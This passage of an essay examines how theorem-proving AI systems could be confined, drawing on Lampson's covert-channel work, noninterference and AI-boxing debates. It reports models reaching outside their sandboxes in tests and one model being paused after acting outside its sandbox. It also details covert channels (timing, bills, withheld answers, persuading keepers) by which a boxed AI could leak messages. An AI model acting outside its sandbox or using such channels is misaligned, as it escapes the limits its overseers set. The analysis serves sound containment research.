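# Covert channels and the confinement of theorem-proving AI systems

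## Theorem-proving AI and three ways to box it

In computer security, confinement means preventing a program from passing information to anyone except its caller, the person or program that started it. Most obviously, a confined program must not write to files that outsiders can read or send anything over a network. It is harder to close covert channels, which carry information through something not meant to carry it, such as the time a program takes to finish or the amount of memory it leaves free. Security researchers have spent about half a century finding, measuring and narrowing these channels.

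Theorem-proving AI is a new case of the confinement problem. Mathematics is unusual among the jobs an AI can do because a small program can check whether the work is correct. Someone who wants to know whether a conjecture is true could in principle seal a very capable AI inside a machine, let it search for a proof, and take out only the checker's answer. How well this confines the AI depends on exactly what information leaves the machine and what kind of AI is inside.

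### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A formal statement is a mathematical claim written in a programming language with exact rules, so a computer can process it without ambiguity. A formal proof is code that establishes the statement and leaves no step for a reader to fill in. People, and now AI systems, write both in a proof assistant. The best-known AI provers of 2026 use the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, its large community library of definitions and proved theorems.

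A complete theorem in Lean can fit on two lines. This one follows an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

```
theorem swap_sides (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line states that, for natural numbers m and n, if m equals n, then n equals m. It names the assumption h. The second line is the proof, which applies `symm`, the library's theorem that an equation holds in both directions, to h. If the second line did not prove the statement, Lean would report an error. But if it contained only `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the file would compile with a warning, so any serious test of a prover has to disallow `sorry`.

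Lean represents a statement as a type, in the sense in which "whole number" and "list" are types in ordinary programming, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof then comes down to checking that an object has the right type, which is mechanical. Users seldom write the object by hand. They write tactics, commands such as `exact`, and Lean expands these into a full proof term. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks the term. The tactics, the search tools and the AI can all be wrong, or even hostile, and a false theorem will still not get through, provided the kernel itself is sound. (In August 2026 Lean had a published post-mortem of a kernel bug, so the proviso is a real one.)

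The kernel does not check whether a statement expresses what a mathematician meant. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, since no proof of the statement could compile. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be worse, because the kernel would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

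So somebody has to read the statement, which can be a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom Math has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, all in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the ones that define the sporadic groups. The same post looks at OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

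When a prover is boxed, a bare "yes" from the proof checker is informative only if a person outside the box specified the statement beforehand. If the AI wrote the definitions, thousands of lines of its output must leave the box for people to inspect before they can interpret the answer.

### The loop between prover and checker

An AI prover usually consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its task and runs the tools it calls. The instructions in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) show the usual pattern. The model receives a formal statement, plans and writes a proof, and sends it to the Lean compiler. If the compiler returns error messages, the model revises the proof and tries again. The prompt describes the compiler as a stronger source of signal than search. Every call costs money from a fixed budget, and the loop ends when the compiler accepts a proof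 or the budget runs out.

To keep the model from changing the question, the harness rebuilds each full submission under the original statement and keeps only the body of the proof. The rules forbid new axioms, which Lean would accept without proof, and `native_decide`, a shortcut that relies on compiled code rather than on the kernel alone. The model may compile fragments to see what happens, but a fragment never counts as a solution.

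*MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes similar precautions in a system that breaks a hard theorem into a plan of smaller statements. The plan stores the original declaration as an "anchor", and the harness compiles and revises the smaller statements in order of dependency. A run counts as solved only when every statement in the plan has a proof, the target still has its original form, and the final text contains no placeholders or axioms added by the system.

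Provers differ in the tools they can use. The tool-equipped prompt in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives the model one tool, a compiler that takes Lean code and returns the result. *OpenProver* (2026) provides three tools, which verify snippets, search Mathlib by meaning, and store useful code for later attempts. OpenProver first looks for a proof in ordinary language, then translates it into Lean, and returns to the informal argument if the translation exposes a flaw. With a local copy of Mathlib and its search index, all of this could in principle run on a machine with no network connection.

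The checker also shapes the model during training, before the model is boxed. *Compile to Compress* (2026) notes that developers now train provers by reinforcement learning, with the Lean compiler as the source of reward. A model trained this way has had long practice at producing whatever the compiler accepts.

Inside the loop, the compiler gives the model long, detailed error messages so that it can learn what to fix. A checker at the wall of a box would instead give the outside world only an answer. A designer can keep these jobs apart by running one copy of Lean next to the model and a separate, clean copy at the exit.

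### Counting what comes out

We can compare boxes by how much information leaves them, measured in bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, and n bits distinguish 2ⁿ messages, so ten bits distinguish 1,024 messages and twenty distinguish a little over a million. Conversely, a sender who can choose among M outputs that the receiver can tell apart can convey at most log₂ M bits by choosing one of them.

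A verdict of "accepted" or "not accepted" therefore carries at most one bit. A page of 2,000 characters, each chosen freely from 64 symbols, can carry six bits per character, or 12,000 bits in all. These are upper limits, and most senders use far less. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since one bit is enough to report that a famous conjecture is true. The count has to include every difference an observer can notice, whether or not anyone intended it. If "accepted" can arrive on Monday or Tuesday and the observer can tell which, there are more than two possible messages, and the verdict can carry more than one bit.

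### Verdict-only, proof-releasing and tool-using provers

A verdict-only prover gets a formal statement, a fixed copy of the library and a budget of computing time. The only information that leaves the box is whether the checker accepted a proof of that statement, and this verdict goes to the person who posed the question. The operators seal or erase the proof, the failed attempts and the model's reasoning, so nobody sees them.

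Mathematicians would find this frustrating, since they generally want to know why a theorem holds, and it is hard to find anyone who works this way. The nearest public example may be the AI formalization leaderboard on Lean's website, where outside teams submit solutions to hard problems and a program called comparator verifies them automatically. The public page links to a proof only when one is available, so for some problems readers learn only that they have been solved. But the team that ran the prover has the whole proof, chose when to submit it, and may have watched the model at work throughout, so the leaderboard doesn't limit what the prover can communicate to its operators.

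A proof-releasing prover can take the same inputs, but an accepted proof leaves the box in full, and people read it or other software builds on it. Publishing the complete Lean text has become normal for the largest results. Anthropic put its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, on GitHub. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and published only 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers over the text and confirmed that every step was valid. No one is likely to read either file in full.

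Machines as well as people use released proofs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on, which means later projects will import them. A Lean file is also a program, so anyone who checks a released proof runs code that the prover wrote. The Xena Project post describes compiling the Fermat proof in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach, because AI-generated code could in theory delete everything on the machine.

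The word "box" applies loosely to a tool-using prover, which is a general AI agent that works on mathematics with a shell (a means of running commands on a computer), files, software packages or a network connection. Its inputs are whatever its operators give it and whatever it fetches itself. Its outputs include papers, programs and messages, and its audience includes every outside computer it contacts.

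Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one such run in unusual detail. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the location of the zeros of a certain function. The model worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's software development tool, and tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When prompted to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and downloaded 54 papers to check whether their finding was new. Most of the human input during the run was encouragement. The run did not settle the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie where the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%.

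Each of those 54 downloads brought information in and also sent a little out, since a server can record which paper is requested and when. Nothing suggests that the model used this to communicate, but a verdict-only prover would not have the opportunity.

### General agents behind the year's proofs

The most prominent mathematical results of 2026 came largely from tool-using or otherwise general systems, whose owners then published the proofs. Anthropic used a general-purpose research model for Fermat's Last Theorem, running it as dozens of agents in a harness based on Claude Code. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The effort succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, an open platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, and the agents finished in 11 days. The kernel checked the finished proof, and a comparator confirmed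 that the theorem's statement matched Mathlib's.

OpenAI's results have a similar origin. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built a harness to steer it through proof strategies. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on questions that had been open for at least a decade. According to a company statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the arguments came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. The tokens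 needed to find them would have cost roughly $2,000 at the public prices of an existing model.

Dedicated provers are still competitive on some tasks. Axiom Prover, from Axiom Math, led the Lean leaderboard in late November with 264 problems solved. But a prover that looks narrow may contain a general model. *MerLean-Prover* uses no fine-tuned model, so any specialization is in its harness.

"Used only for mathematics" describes a model's deployment, meaning the tasks its operators set and the tools they connected. It indicates very little about what the model could do with other tasks and tools. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a clear example. During limited internal use, the model that had disproved the unit distance conjecture acted outside its sandbox while working on other tasks, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company restored limited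 access after training the model further and adding new evaluations and a monitor that follows whole sessions rather than single actions.

A more capable model may be no easier to contain, even if it is better behaved on average. Anthropic's engineers write that such models make mistakes less often but are better at reaching a goal in ways their operators did not foresee, including ways around limits that no one had stated. The company has since tried to measure this tendency. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something just outside that would help finish the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

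*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test used 26 weakened environments and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and that the models ran without the safeguards that ship with released products. In 25.8% of scenarios, the older Mythos 5 went outside the sandbox and used what it found in ways that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The newest models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. Telling a model what kind of sandbox it was in and listing six rules about the boundary made it 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. When the researchers added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions before they ran, models reached outside in only 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

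These figures come from software tasks designed to tempt the model, not from mathematics, so they don't estimate how often a prover would leave its box in ordinary use. The drop is still large and easy to obtain. But much of it comes from the model following rules it was given, and confinement in the security sense has to hold even if the program ignores them. Siren also counts only attempts to reach past the boundary, so a model that stayed inside and hid a message in its permitted output would pass the test.

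## What confinement means, from Lampson's rules to noninterference

The confinement problem got its name and most of its vocabulary from Lampson's three-page paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). On the shared computers of the early 1970s, people often ran programs that belonged to somebody else. Lampson asked how they could be sure that such a program wasn't passing their data back to its owner.

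### The customer, the service and its owner

Lampson's setting has three parties: a customer with confidential data, a program (the service) that the customer calls, and the service's owner, who must not learn the data. For example, a firm might sell a tax program that needs a client's full accounts, which the firm would like to see.

Ordinary access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but the service may still do its job badly or leak the data that the customer gave it. The customer can point to wrong output as evidence of bad work, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program. In formal mathematics the kernel guards against bad work by rejecting invalid proofs, but a program that finds a valid proof may still leak data.

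Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program without having to understand it first. Some programs that work when unconfined will therefore stop working under confinement. Lampson's standard is the right one for AI because certification is not a realistic alternative. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that learned systems generally have no complete specification to certify them against.

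### Seven ways to leak

Lampson lists seven leaks, numbered from 0 to 6. The first four are straightforward. A service with memory can keep the data and hand it over the next time its owner calls it (0). It can write the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory (1), or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears (2). It can send a message to another program that the owner controls (3).

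Leak 4 is the bill, which can't be blocked because the owner has to receive a copy. The service can choose an amount that encodes something about the customer. If it can set the last two digits of the price freely, it has 100 possible amounts and can send about 6.6 bits with each bill. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. Computing time can carry information in the same way if the owner pays for it, so Lampson's remedy is to make the customer pay.

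The last two leaks, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Labs, are subtler. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A service that has permission only to read a file can therefore make it busy or free, and the owner's program can find out which by trying to write to it (5). This sends one bit, and the two programs can repeat the process to send as many as they like.

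Leak 6 works through the speed of the machine. The service varies how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and another program running at the same time detects the change in performance. Other users also affect the speed, so the channel is noisy. But with codes from information theory, the service can still send a message reliably as long as its effect on the system isn't zero, though the rate may be very low.

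In the lecture slides *Confinement*, Hook (2007) identifies resource sharing as the root problem, because the more efficiently an operating system and its hardware share resources, the greater the risk of covert channels. This makes confinement awkward economically as well as technically, since sharing makes large computers affordable.

### Isolation, transitivity, masking and enforcement

Lampson's first requirement prevents leak 0. A confined program must be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next.

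Given that, total isolation is enough to ensure confinement. Under this rule, a confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because "calls" has to include every request to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time. Leak 5 uses only innocent-looking requests to open and close files. Leak 6 doesn't need even those, because the supervisor steps in automatically whenever a program uses the disk or uses up its turn on the processor.

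A more workable rule is transitivity. If a confined program calls another program, the system must confine that program too unless the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

To deserve that trust, the supervisor's designers have to list every possible channel and block each one. Lampson wrote that the number of channels is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Lampson gave examples of every kind of channel he could think of and, for the sake of argument, treated the list as sufficient. The rules that follow therefore show how to block known channels but don't guarantee that the list is complete.

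Lampson sorted the channels into three categories:

- **Storage channels** use anything the supervisor keeps that the service can change and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Leaks 0 to 3 and leak 5 belong here.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill.
- **Covert channels** are things nobody intended for communication at all, such as the service's effect on the system's load.

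Later writers widened the term "covert channel" to include storage channels, and this is now its usual meaning. They still disagree about how to distinguish storage channels from timing channels.

Lampson considered storage fairly easy to handle once the designers have identified all of it. To stop leak 5, for instance, the supervisor can give the confined program a private copy of the file when someone else tries to write to the original. The writer then proceeds without learning that anyone was reading the file.

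For the other two categories, the principle is masking, which means that the caller, rather than the confined program, determines everything that goes into the channel. This can work even for a bill, although customers don't normally set their own prices. Lampson compares it to a purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount from them, and the vendor can accept or refuse the job. Because the service doesn't choose the amount, it can't hide information in it.

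The supervisor must also enforce masking by making the program's visible behavior match what the caller specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson called this conceptually straightforward but possibly expensive. A customer who can tolerate some leakage can choose the cheaper option of leaving the covert channels open but limiting their capacity.

### Lipner on the cost of hiding time

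Two years later, Lipner's *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) examined what it would take to close each kind of channel. Lipner described the problem as preventing a borrowed program from stealing the borrower's information for its author. For storage channels, Lipner proposed proving that the operating system enforces a formal security policy, under which a borrowed program cannot copy what it has read to anywhere its author could look.

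Timing channels were harder to close. A program can vary its use of resources, and its author can notice the effect by watching a clock. Lipner suggested a scheme for closing such channels. Closing the storage and legitimate channels would reduce efficiency only a little, but closing the covert channel seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", in a passage that Hook quotes. For example, if a job usually takes a minute but occasionally takes an hour, hiding the difference means making it always take an hour.

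Even the storage half was less settled than Lipner's comment suggested. In *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal MIT working paper written a month before the conference at which Lipner was to present, Saltzer (1975) showed that one of the two policies Lipner had recommended for closing storage channels could open a new one. Under this "high water mark" rule, a new file automatically becomes as secret as the most secret thing its creator has read, so outsiders can't read it. But if outsiders can detect that the file exists, a confined program can send them a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 files for them to count. Saltzer thought the other policy avoided this problem because it appeared to prevent a program from creating anything that less trusted users could detect.

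### Defining the absence of any channel

Saltzer's example shows the weakness of working from a list, since every repair can add an item to it. The alternative is to define what it means for a system to have no channels, and then prove that a given system meets the definition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave the standard definition, which they called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models*.

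They model a system as a machine with sets of users, states and commands. The machine starts in a fixed initial state. When a user issues a command, one function determines the machine's next state. A second function determines what each user sees in each state. A history is a finite sequence of commands, each labeled with the user who issued it.

Let G and H be groups of users. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the history w, and erase(G, w) for the history that remains after deleting every command that a member of G issued. Then:

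```
G does not interfere with H if and only if,
for every history w and every user u in H,

    view(u, w) = view(u, erase(G, w))
```

The equation means that if we delete everything G did from any possible history of the machine and rerun the rest from the start, nobody in H can see a difference. G then has no way to send H anything. The definition does not refer to particular channels such as files, locks or bills. It covers every code that members of G might agree on, because the equation must hold for every history, and it covers collusion, because G can contain any number of users.

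Noninterference also applies in one direction at a time. A confined prover must not interfere with outsiders, but outsiders can still send it statements. Goguen and Meseguer call a group isolated when it doesn't interfere with outsiders and they don't interfere with it.

A proof of noninterference covers only what the model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the second function includes everything the system shows to a user, and they set aside whatever people learn in other ways. If a designer leaves the clock out of the model, the proof does not rule out leak 6. Instead of listing the channels, as Lampson tried to do, the designer has to list everything an observer can see, which is probably easier but can still miss something. Someone also has to show that the actual code behaves like the model, and researchers have since done this with machine-checked proofs for a few small operating-system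 kernels.

### A prover that satisfies the definition is useless

An example system has two users, Prover and Reader. A formal statement is fixed in advance, and the machine stores one word, which starts as "no". Prover has two commands. *Submit* sends a candidate proof to the checker, and the word changes to "yes" if the checker accepts it. *Think* runs a private computation that leaves the word unchanged. Reader sees only the word and has one command, *look*, which changes nothing.

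Suppose that q is a valid proof of the statement.

| History | Reader sees | History without Prover's commands | Reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover thinks, Reader looks | no | Reader looks | no |
| Prover submits q, Reader looks | yes | Reader looks | no |

The second row violates noninterference, and no redesign can remove the violation without losing the benefit. If Prover does not interfere with Reader, then Reader always sees exactly what they would have seen if Prover had never run. But a prover is useful only because its work changes what somebody outside learns.

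A "yes" tells Reader that the statement is provable, which was true all along, and also that Prover chose to submit a proof. Prover could have found q and withheld it, so this choice can carry a bit.

Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and nondeducability* give the example of a password check, which violates noninterference because it has to reveal whether a guess was right, and that depends on the secret password. The remedy is declassification, in which the designers specify what information about the secret may be released and require noninterference for everything else.

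### Specifying a permitted release

Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows such exceptions, because one can erase only certain commands instead of everything a group did. A designer of the toy system could require that all of Prover's commands except *submit* make no difference to Reader. This requirement would still catch real leaks. For example, if Reader's screen also showed the amount of free memory, and *think* used some memory, erasing a *think* would change the screen and the system would fail the test.

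However, the requirement doesn't limit what passes through *submit*. A machine that showed Reader the full text of the submitted proof would still meet it, although Reader would receive pages of Prover's writing instead of one word. A useful specification has to state what Reader may learn from a submission. For a verdict, it could require that Reader sees the same thing whenever two histories contain the same commands from Reader and end in the same verdict. Reader could then learn nothing from the submission except whether the verdict was "yes" or "no".

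Even this has a gap, because Reader can look more than once and notice when the word changes. With 1,000 looks, Reader could see any of 1,001 sequences, since "yes" can first appear at any look or never. Prover can choose among them by delaying its submission, and so send just under ten bits through a machine that was supposed to release one. The specification therefore needs a fixed moment of release, with a blank screen until then. Goguen and Meseguer allow conditions under which a command has no effect unless the earlier history meets some test, so a designer could make *submit* count only once and only at the appointed time.

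The Purdue slides give a pessimistic view of declassification in general, because programmers would have too much work specifying every permitted release in a large program. A prover that releases only a verdict is an unusually easy case, because one sentence can specify the permitted release and one small program, the checker at the exit, can carry it out.

That checker still needs its own precise rule. Earlier systems often handled exceptions by declaring some component a "trusted process" and exempting it from the security policy. Goguen and Meseguer considered it unnecessarily dangerous to leave a component unrestricted, and wanted designers to state exactly how it could interact with the rest of the system. A checker at the boundary of a box reads the entire proof, so it could leak the entire proof if nobody had specified its output.

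### Who the caller is when the program is an AI

Lampson's setting fits one kind of AI prover without changes. A mathematician with an unpublished conjecture is the customer, the AI is the service, and the company that sells access to it is the owner. The mathematician wants the proof without the company finding out what they are working on. If the company keeps transcripts and trains its next model on them, the service has memory, as in leak 0.

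The bill can also leak information. A prover such as Goedel-Architect stops as soon as the compiler accepts a proof, so how much of its budget it uses depends on how long the search took, and a prover could prolong the search to adjust that figure. Lampson's purchase order suggests charging the full budget every time to prevent this.

Most discussions of boxing an AI instead treat the model itself as the sender, and its developer may be guarding the box rather than acting as an accomplice. The receiver could be another copy of the model, a computer on the network, or a person who reads the output. Schroeder de Witt treats both the service and its owner as learned agents that can coordinate, and argues that even a tiny leak between them could do great harm.

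Confining an AI also changes what must be kept inside. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed guidelines for AI sandboxing software that would protect against information leakage, social engineering (manipulating people into doing something) and cyberattacks from inside the container. Classical confinement handles some of these dangers much better than others.

Lampson was concerned with programs that leak a customer's secrets. A program could also send out instructions of its own, such as a message to another AI or code that attacks the computer reading it. Masking and noninterference apply regardless of where information came from, so a system that blocks secrets from reaching outsiders also blocks these instructions.

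By definition, a confined program may tell its caller anything. Lampson's paper addresses the risk that a program will steal the caller's data, but not the risk that it will influence the caller. If an AI persuades the mathematician to connect the box to a network, Lampson's rules don't prohibit any of the messages it sent up to that point, because they all went to the one person entitled to receive them.

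Designers can repair this by making the caller a small trusted program, consisting of the harness and a clean copy of the checker, and treating everyone else as an outsider, including the mathematician who posed the question. The verdict then takes the place of Lampson's bill. An outsider has to receive it, so the designers can't remove it, but they can fix its form. All three dangers become cases of one problem, which is how much the confined program can convey to outsiders.

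### Chalmers and Yampolskiy on leakproof AI

A debate in philosophy linked boxed AI to Lampson's paper. David Chalmers had considered a "leakproof singularity", in which people would create very advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out, and watch it to find out whether it was safe. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible or at least pointless, because an AI must affect us to be useful, and even observing it lets information out of the box.

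Chalmers went further and concluded that an AI far more intelligent than humans would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. If it could communicate, it could promise to cure diseases, or use its knowledge of human psychology to work out what would persuade its keepers to release it. If it had read human texts, it could plan its behavior for human observers even without talking to anyone. Chalmers still thought an imperfect box was worth having for earlier and weaker systems.

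The first step is sound, and the toy system also shows formally that a prover is pointless if it makes no difference to its reader. The second step depends on how much gets out, and in what form. Chalmers's box exists so that people can watch what is inside. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) likewise concerns research teams that test an AI before using it, and testers need to see a good deal of its behavior. A prover's operators don't need to watch it if they only want the checker's verdict. A choice between two words that somebody else picked in advance leaves little room for persuasion, although a single "yes" can still affect what people do next.

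Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, recast Chalmers's problem as an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", descended from Lampson's. After reviewing existing proposals, Yampolskiy offered a protocol for a more secure box, meant only to delay harm while people benefited from the system inside. People would submit only safe questions with two equally likely answers that they could also work out without the system, and a group of experts could review each question first.

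There's little reason to ask a superintelligence a question that people can answer themselves. Formal proof gets around this difficulty because the kernel lets people verify a "yes" that they could never have computed.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, Chalmers praised this analysis and found the connection to Lampson's 1973 problem especially interesting. But he doubted Yampolskiy's view that the AI should never leave the box, even if people had reason to think it benign. Chalmers argued that somebody will probably build an unconfined system eventually, and it would be better if the first one were benign.

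Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic about boxes of any kind. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes it as generally agreed that restricted environments and similar limits on an AI's capabilities are at best temporary safety measures. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* goes further and argues that total containment is impossible in principle, because computability theory shows that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

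This is a serious obstacle for a guard who has to decide whether a program is harmful before letting it act. It matters much less for confinement in Lampson's sense, which constrains a program while it runs and doesn't require predicting what it will do. If a computer has no network connection, no program running on it can use one. It is harder to know whether the designers have found all the other channels, and this depends more on engineering and physics than on computability.

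### Three provers under Lampson's rules

A tool-using prover breaks the transitivity rule the first time it downloads something, because it calls a program, the server, that its operators have not confined and have no reason to trust. Masking would require the operators to decide every request in advance, including its timing. They could do that by copying every paper and package the prover might need into its confined environment before it starts, but then it would no longer need the network.

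A proof-releasing prover can obey Lampson's rules while it runs. It can work offline, with a trusted operating system and local copies of Lean and Mathlib, and the operators can wipe its memory after each statement. If the proof goes only to the caller, who shows it to nobody, Lampson's definition permits it, however much it may influence that one reader. But once the caller publishes the proof, the prover has an output to the world that the caller did not determine. Masking would require the caller to dictate the text of the proof, and a caller who could do that would not need a prover. The kernel doesn't help, because it checks only that the proof is valid, not why the prover chose it over another valid proof.

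A verdict-only prover comes closest to meeting Lampson's rules. The operators can make it memoryless by erasing everything between statements, and they can meet the transitivity rule by putting every program it calls inside the box. For enforcement, they can run it for the same length of time on every statement, charge the same amount, and announce the result at a preset time.

If the mathematician who posed the question counts as the caller and keeps the answer private, the verdict is not a leak, and the arrangement can in principle satisfy all of Lampson's rules. If the mathematician counts as an outsider, which is the safer assumption for an AI that might try to influence people, masking is incomplete only because the caller controls the verdict's form, timing and recipient but not its value, since the prover can always withhold a proof. The prover can then leak at most one bit per statement,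 or a hundred bits for a hundred statements, which puts the arrangement under Lampson's less demanding option of bounding the capacity. Either way, the operators rely on a trustworthy operating system and a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone could be sure such a list was complete.

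## The argument for releasing only a yes-or-no verdict

People proposed releasing only a checker's verdict long before there was an AI to apply the idea to. In the blog post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) imagined a hostile and extremely capable AI, a "genie", and asked how anyone could safely get mathematics out of it. A filter that passed only valid proofs would not be enough, because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could still contain an encoded threat that tricked its readers into giving the genie more influence. Christiano then suggested a filter that reports only whether the genie succeeded, and rewards or punishes it accordingly. The genie can then send only one bit, so its keepers can think through everything it might do.

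*Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a fuller version of the argument. In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most ordinary mathematics. Lean has a different foundation, but the argument works the same way for both.

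### From a chamber on the Moon to one bit

The entry is a dialogue between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob, who keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob replies that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on the currents in the computer's transistors, which the AI might learn to control. Alice adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. Bob says the AI can still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits, and when Bob points out that their timing could carry a message, she has them sent at a fixed time.

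Bob then asks what useful things anyone could learn from so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies would be better for the world. Bob answers that nobody could trust the reply, because an AI with bad goals might choose the policy that favored a future hostile AI. Shortening the answer further would not help, since one bit is enough to lie about a question that people can't check.

So Alice proposes instead that the AI write proofs of theorems that people have chosen beforehand. A verifier would read each proof, output 0 or 1, and then be destroyed with thermite. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work", but objects that it is now useless.

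### The premises

People have to choose the statement before the AI starts work, because a prover that could choose which of 1,024 statements to prove could send ten bits by its choice. People also have to check that the statement means what they intended. Four days after OpenAI's October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

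In an example from the Xena Project post, a paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A "yes" from the checker would have been correct but would have misled anyone who thought it was about the conjecture. Other statements are much easier to inspect. The Lean statement of a result about the Riemann zeta function is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues think leaves little room for rigging.

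The checker must also be sound, meaning that it accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms. The axioms must be consistent, because every statement follows from inconsistent axioms and a "yes" would then mean nothing. Few mathematicians worry that ZF is inconsistent, but a bug in the checker's code is an ordinary engineering risk.

The operators must release the verdict at a preset time and destroy everything else, including any memory the AI could pass to a later run. While the AI is running, outsiders must not be able to observe anything else about the machine, including its power use, heat or Bob's radio waves. The dialogue deals with this very demanding premise in a few lines.

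### What the prover can still choose

If all the premises hold, the prover can't write anything to a human reader, leave notes for a later copy of itself or get a false statement accepted. It can only submit a valid proof or fail to submit one.

The operators can build the box to accept only proofs of the statement, or to accept proofs of either the statement or its negation. Accepting both is more useful, because conjectures often turn out to be false. Of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release, 78 ended in a counterexample.

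| The mathematical facts | Box that accepts only the statement | Box that accepts the statement or its negation |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is provable | "yes" or silence | "proved" or silence |
| The negation is provable | silence | "disproved" or silence |
| Neither is provable | silence | silence |

The prover has at most two options for any given statement, so it can send at most one bit per question, even through the box with three possible outputs. An observer who doesn't know the answer can learn up to log₂ 3 bits (about 1.6) from that box, but some of this is information about mathematics, which the prover can't alter.

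A sound checker rules out false answers, the problem Bob raised with the question on policies. It doesn't reduce the number of bits, because an oracle that answered "yes" or "no" without a checker would also send at most one bit per question.

If OpenAI had published only a yes-or-no verdict on each of its 290 theorems that have Lean code, the verdicts would have carried at most 290 bits, enough for about 36 characters of plain text.

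But a full count also has to include the problems the model left unanswered, because silence can carry information too. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Seeing an answer or silence for each problem could give an observer up to 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, enough for a paragraph of text. A model able to settle only 372 of them could choose whether to answer only those, so it could send at most 47 bytes. Since outsiders can't tell how many problems the model could have settled, a cautious operator would have to assume 500 bytes.

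### Whether a bare verdict is worth having

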